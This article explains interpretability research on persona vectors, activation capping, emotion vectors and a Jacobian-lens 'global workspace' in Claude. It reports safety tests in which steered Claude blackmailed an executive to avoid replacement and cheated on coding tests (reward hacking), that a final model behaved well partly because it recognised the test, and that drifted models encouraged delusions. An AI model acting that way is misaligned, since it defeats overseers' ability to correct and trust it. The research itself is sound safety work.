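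A competing method, inoculation prompting, adds a request for the bad trait to the training prompts and omits it after training. It needs no access to activations, and in Grant and colleagues' tests it sometimes worked far better than preventative steering. On Llama 3.1 8B, it cut the evil score to 1, compared with 56 for preventative steering. Preventative steering had a clearer advantage in removing a trait than in preventing one. When a Qwen model was already strongly evil and training on evil data continued, preventative steering lowered its score by 61 points relative to unprotected training, while inoculation prompting lowered it by less than one.

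### Flagging training data

Persona vectors can also help developers find problematic data before training on it. The team gave each training sample a score called the projection difference, which estimates how much the sample would strengthen a trait. Anthropic's article gives no formula, but the name suggests subtracting one score along the persona vector from another. In the toy example, a sycophantic training reply scores 5. If the model's own reply to the same question would score 0, the difference is 5 and the sample should be checked. If the model's own reply would also score 5, the difference is 0 and training on the sample would add little sycophancy.

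The team tried this on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with language models. For each trait, they fine-tuned models on high-scoring, low-scoring or randomly chosen samples. Models trained on high-scoring samples showed more of the trait than those trained on random samples, and models trained on low-scoring samples usually showed less. Training on the selected samples and observing the result gives stronger evidence than a correlation within the data.

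The pattern held even after another language model had removed every sample that openly showed the trait, so the method catches samples that someone reading the text would miss. For example, some requests for romantic or sexual role-play activated the sycophancy vector, and replies to vague questions encouraged hallucination. A filter for flattery or false statements could easily miss both.

### Limits and the Assistant Axis

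The August 2025 experiments used only two models, the same versions of Llama and Qwen as in the May project. Both were far smaller than the leading systems of the time, so the results do not show how well the method would work on those systems. Chen's 2026 research on emotion vectors applied a similar approach to Claude.

Later studies found that how well the process works depends on the trait, although Anthropic describes it as working in principle for any trait. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), which covers 36 vectors, steering was most reliable for traits that affect a text's overall structure and style, and least reliable for unusual styles or ones that appear only in places. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) calls some traits "intractable" because the method produces no usable signal for them. This can happen when a model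 refuses to write the bad examples that the comparison needs, which is a problem for a safety tool because the most harmful traits are the most likely to trigger refusals.

Developers must also know which trait to look for. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), including Lindsey but not Chen, addressed this limitation in a follow-up, *The Assistant Axis*. They extracted vectors for 275 characters, including a consultant and a ghost, in three models of 27 to 70 billion parameters. The main difference among the characters was how much each resembled the helpful assistant that developers train a model to be. The team called this direction the Assistant Axis. It gives one general measure of whether a model is drifting away from the assistant character, regardless of which character it is drifting toward.

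In simulated conversations, coding and writing tasks kept the models close to the assistant. Therapy-like conversations and discussions about AI consciousness drew them away, and some then encouraged delusions or suicidal thoughts. To prevent this, Lu and colleagues set a minimum score along the axis, a method they call activation capping:

new h = h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where h is the activation, v is the axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the score and τ is the minimum. If the score is above τ, nothing changes. If it is 2 below, the formula adds 2v and brings it back up to τ.

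Capping leaves most replies unchanged, so it avoids much of the harm from constant steering. It cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that ask a model to play a harmful character, with no loss on four capability tests. In its summary of the work, Anthropic puts the reduction at roughly 50%. The three models were larger than the two Chen used but not among the most capable, and none reasoned at length during the tests.

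The axis is little help in identifying what kind of character has replaced the assistant. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant along the axis, but models playing the demon gave more harmful answers. To tell such characters apart, developers still need vectors for particular traits.

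## Interpretability research at Anthropic in 2026

Chen's fellowship work on personas used small open models. In 2026 Chen worked on Claude, mainly for the April paper on emotion concepts. Sofroniew and colleagues wanted to know why Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes seems enthusiastic or frustrated, and whether the cause also affects its decisions.

Chen, one of the five core research contributors, led the search for emotions that a character has but does not show, and wrote a significant part of the paper. Nicholas Sofroniew led the experiments on what the emotion vectors represent and on Claude's preferences. Isaac Kauvar measured the vectors in transcripts of misbehaviour, and William Saunders studied how training changed their activity. Jack Lindsey, who had mentored the persona vectors project, ran steering experiments and supervised the study.

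### From stories to emotion vectors

The team listed 171 words for emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, all about a character feeling that emotion, for a total of about 205,000 stories. The team told Claude not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so it had to convey desperation, for example, through what the character did, said or thought.

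The team ran the stories through Claude and averaged its activations over each one, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear. To get each emotion's vector, they averaged the results over all the stories for that emotion and subtracted the mean across all 171 emotions. Persona vectors instead contrast a trait with its opposite.

The resulting difference, d, could still reflect things unrelated to emotion. To remove some of these, the team recorded Claude's activations on emotionally neutral dialogues and found the directions u₁, u₂ and so on along which those activations varied most. They took enough directions to account for half of the variation. The emotion vector v is what remains of d after subtracting the part of it that lies along each direction:

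v = d − Σ ⟨d, uᵢ⟩ uᵢ

Here each uᵢ has length 1, and ⟨d, uᵢ⟩ is the score of d along it. The main findings also held without this step.

In one check, a cheerful user reports taking the painkiller Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When the team raised the dose from 1,000 to a life-threatening 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in Claude's later layers. Only the dose had changed, so the vector must respond to the message's meaning as well as to emotional words.

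The vectors also differ mainly in how pleasant and how intense the emotions are, the two dimensions psychologists often use to describe human feelings. Sofroniew and colleagues do not find this surprising, because a much simpler analysis of the emotion words might produce the same pattern.

### Effects on preferences

To test whether the vectors affect Claude's choices, the team listed 64 activities and had Claude choose between two at a time, 4,032 times. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players by their wins and losses. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

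They then asked Claude how it would feel about each activity and measured the vectors' activation as it read the description. Activation correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71 for the "blissful" vector and −0.74 for the "hostile" vector.

The team then used steering to test for a causal effect. They added each of 35 vectors in turn while Claude read half of the activities, and left the other half unsteered. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' Elo ratings by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by an average of 303. In chess, a player rated 212 points above an opponent is expected to score about 77%. Across the 35 vectors, the effect of steering had a correlation of 0.85 with how well each vector had tracked preferences before steering.

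However, some of the change in preferences may have come from Claude misreading the activities under such strong steering. Claude normally refused when the team asked it to describe helping to defraud elderly people. With the "blissful" vector at a strength of 0.3, it called the fraud "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, the strength used in the preference test, its reply did not mention fraud.

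### Desperation, calm and misbehaviour

Much weaker steering changed what Claude did in safety tests. In one test, Claude plays a company's email assistant and learns from emails that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. The team recorded how often Claude tried blackmail. In another, Claude has to write code that passes a set of tests, but no honest solution can pass them all. The team recorded how often it cheated, which researchers call reward hacking. The table gives results for one blackmail scenario and one coding task, with steering at a strength of 0.05.

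| Steering | Blackmail | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Adding "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Subtracting "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Adding "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Subtracting "calm" | 66% | 100% |

The pattern was similar across seven coding tasks. At a strength of 0.1, Claude cheated about 70% of the time with the "desperate" vector added and about 5% with it subtracted.

Adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector made blackmail less common, so the effect does not depend simply on whether an emotion is pleasant. A little anger made blackmail more common, but with a lot of anger, Claude sometimes exposed the affair to the whole company, which left it with nothing to use as blackmail.

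Adding the "calm", "happy" or "loving" vector made Claude more sycophantic, so a calmer model is not safer in every way. Subtracting any of these vectors made it harsher. In one example, a user believes their paintings predict the future. Claude normally disagreed politely and suggested a way to test the idea. With the "loving" vector added, it called the paintings "a profound gift". With the "calm" vector subtracted, it swore at the user and demanded they see a psychiatrist immediately.

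The steering did not always show in Claude's writing. In the coding example with the "desperate" vector added, Claude reasoned methodically and cheated without any sign of desperation. Someone who read only the text would have missed the cause, which is an argument for monitoring activations as well.

The blackmail results come from an early version of Sonnet 4.5. The final version never attempted blackmail because it was too aware that the scenario was a test.

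### Chen's search for hidden emotions

Emotion vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the words Claude is reading or about to write. If a furious character talks calmly about the weather, the "angry" vector may activate only weakly. Chen looked for a pattern that would reveal a character's emotion throughout a text, whether or not the character expressed it.

The team generated dialogues in which characters showed their emotions, hid them, or discussed a neutral topic that gave them no reason to mention their emotions. They trained a classifier on Claude's activations to identify which of 15 emotions a character had. It was right 71% of the time when characters showed their emotions, 76% when they hid them, and 39% when they discussed a neutral topic, compared with the 7% expected from guessing.

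The classifier did much worse on ordinary documents, where its signal was weak and the passages with the strongest signal contained little emotion. It had probably learned quirks of the generated dialogues. The team found no good evidence that Claude keeps a continuous record of a character's mood. Claude might still store one in a form the method cannot detect, or it might instead work out the emotion from earlier text when needed.

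A related set of dialogues gave a clearer result. In each, a character feels one of the 15 emotions but displays another, and the set covers every such pairing. In one dialogue, Cameron is desperate after missing a promotion but calmly tells a coworker that the successful candidate will do well. The team averaged Claude's activations over lines like these to get a vector for each unexpressed emotion.

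For negative emotions, these vectors were most active when someone seemed to be denying or hiding a feeling, for instance by saying "I am not angry". The team named them emotion deflection vectors. They point in very different directions from the ordinary vectors for the same emotions.

Steering experiments supported this interpretation. In one scene, David owes money to a man who has threatened to kill him, and a friend offers to help. Without steering, Claude has David admit he is afraid. With the fear deflection vector added, David answers, "I'm not afraid. I'm a man. I'm not afraid of anything."

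The anger deflection vector was active when Claude replied calmly to users' insults and when it wrote a blackmail email in polite language. Steering with the deflection vectors had little or no effect on how often Claude attempted blackmail. A vector for hidden anger would probably have had more effect, so this is evidence against the interpretation that Claude was secretly angry. The anger deflection vector was also active in response to some very friendly messages, which the team could not explain.

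### What "functional emotions" means

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning that internal representations of emotion concepts lead it to express itself and behave in ways modelled on people under the influence of an emotion. They do not claim that Claude feels anything. The same representations are active for Claude, for users and for fictional characters, and Claude has no hormones or racing heart.

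Sofroniew and colleagues think that Claude learned most of these representations from human writing, because predicting what a character will do next often requires tracking how the character feels. They argue that the assistant is itself a character the model plays, so the representations it uses for characters also shape what it does for users and shouldn't be dismissed as part of an act.

Later training changed how active the vectors were. In emotionally charged conversations, it made "brooding" and "gloomy" more active and "playful" and "enthusiastic" less active. Before this training, when asked how it felt about Anthropic retiring it, the model said it had no strong fear of being shut down. Afterward, it said it found "something unsettling about obsolescence", if it has anything like continuous experience. Since training can change these answers, they are weak evidence of what Claude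 feels, if it feels anything.

*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (June 2026) compares the findings with how emotions work in living things and finds only partial support for the term. In people, the same emotion can involve different brain activity at different times, but the Anthropic team describes consistent, distinct patterns in Claude. Human emotions also reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, while Claude's emotion vectors, according to the paper, influence its output without doing this.

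The consistency may come partly from the method, since averaging over 1,200 stories always produces a single vector and cannot show whether Claude represents desperation differently on different occasions. The criticism about reorganisation is harder to answer. Steering changed Claude's preferences and its willingness to use blackmail, which resembles a change in motivation, but the results provide little evidence about attention or the speed of decisions.

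The April paper predates this critique but discusses a similar objection, that human emotions last and Claude's vectors mostly do not. Sofroniew and colleagues argue that this may be the wrong standard for a language model, which can use any earlier part of a conversation to recover the relevant emotion when needed. They add that the difference from human emotions may not matter for understanding what a model does. The steering results support this narrower claim.

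They also warn that training a model not to express negative emotions could teach it to conceal them, and that this habit could spread to other kinds of dishonesty, though this is still a hypothesis.

### The global workspace paper

Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* on 6 July 2026. Anthropic's page lists Chen as the sixth author. Six of Chen's co-authors from the emotion paper also worked on it, including Sofroniew, Kauvar and Lindsey. Lindsey again supervised, and devised the paper's main tool, the Jacobian lens, with first author Wes Gurnee.

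The lens lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later. Researchers must choose an emotion before they can find its vector, but the lens covers every token in the model's vocabulary at once.

It works by estimating the effect of small changes. If researchers slightly alter an activation h in a middle layer, the change carries through the remaining layers and alters the final-layer activation h′, both at the same token and at later ones. A Jacobian is a grid of numbers that records how much each entry of h′ changes for a small change in each entry of h. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these grids over many token positions in 1,000 prompts:

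J = average of ∂h′/∂h

They then used the average to read any activation from that layer:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

J h estimates what the activation will lead to, and norm puts it on a standard scale. W, the model's own final matrix, gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Averaging over many prompts removes effects specific to one text and leaves the words the activation generally makes more likely.

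The team calls the patterns found by the lens the J-space. Their main finding is that Claude also uses these patterns to reason. If a prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Claude answers 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens finds it in between. When the team replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6. According to Liang, swaps like this changed Sonnet 4.5's answer as intended on 70% of 50 two-step questions.

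Much of what Claude does bypasses the J-space. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test where Claude read a Spanish passage and the team replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then identified the language as French, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. This limits the lens as a safety tool, because a model might carry out a well-practised kind of misbehaviour without using the J-space.

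The lens also helps show that the final version of Sonnet 4.5 refrained from blackmail partly because it recognised the test. As Claude read the emails in a similar scenario, its J-space contained "fake" and "fictional". When the team removed patterns like these, Claude attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before.

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that people become conscious of information when it enters a shared "workspace" that many otherwise separate brain processes can use. Anthropic invited comments from two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory and who discussed the findings with Lindsey before publication.

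In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) call the discovery "a landmark in consciousness research". Their two criteria for machine consciousness are that information is available for flexible use throughout the system and that the system monitors itself. They conclude that the J-space meets the first criterion, but they see only preliminary signs of the second.

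They also point out differences from the brain. The lens finds about 25 active concepts at a time, which may amount to only about six separate ideas, whereas human working memory holds three or four items. Looping signals keep the brain's workspace active, but signals in Claude pass through the layers in one direction for each token. Claude also has no body and no lasting memory of events.

The J-space has different implications for consciousness under different theories. Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of something simply means that it has entered the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience.

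On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team shifted its focus from fully explaining neural networks toward safety work that can produce useful results within 18 months, as Lindsey described in *Interpretability team priorities update*.
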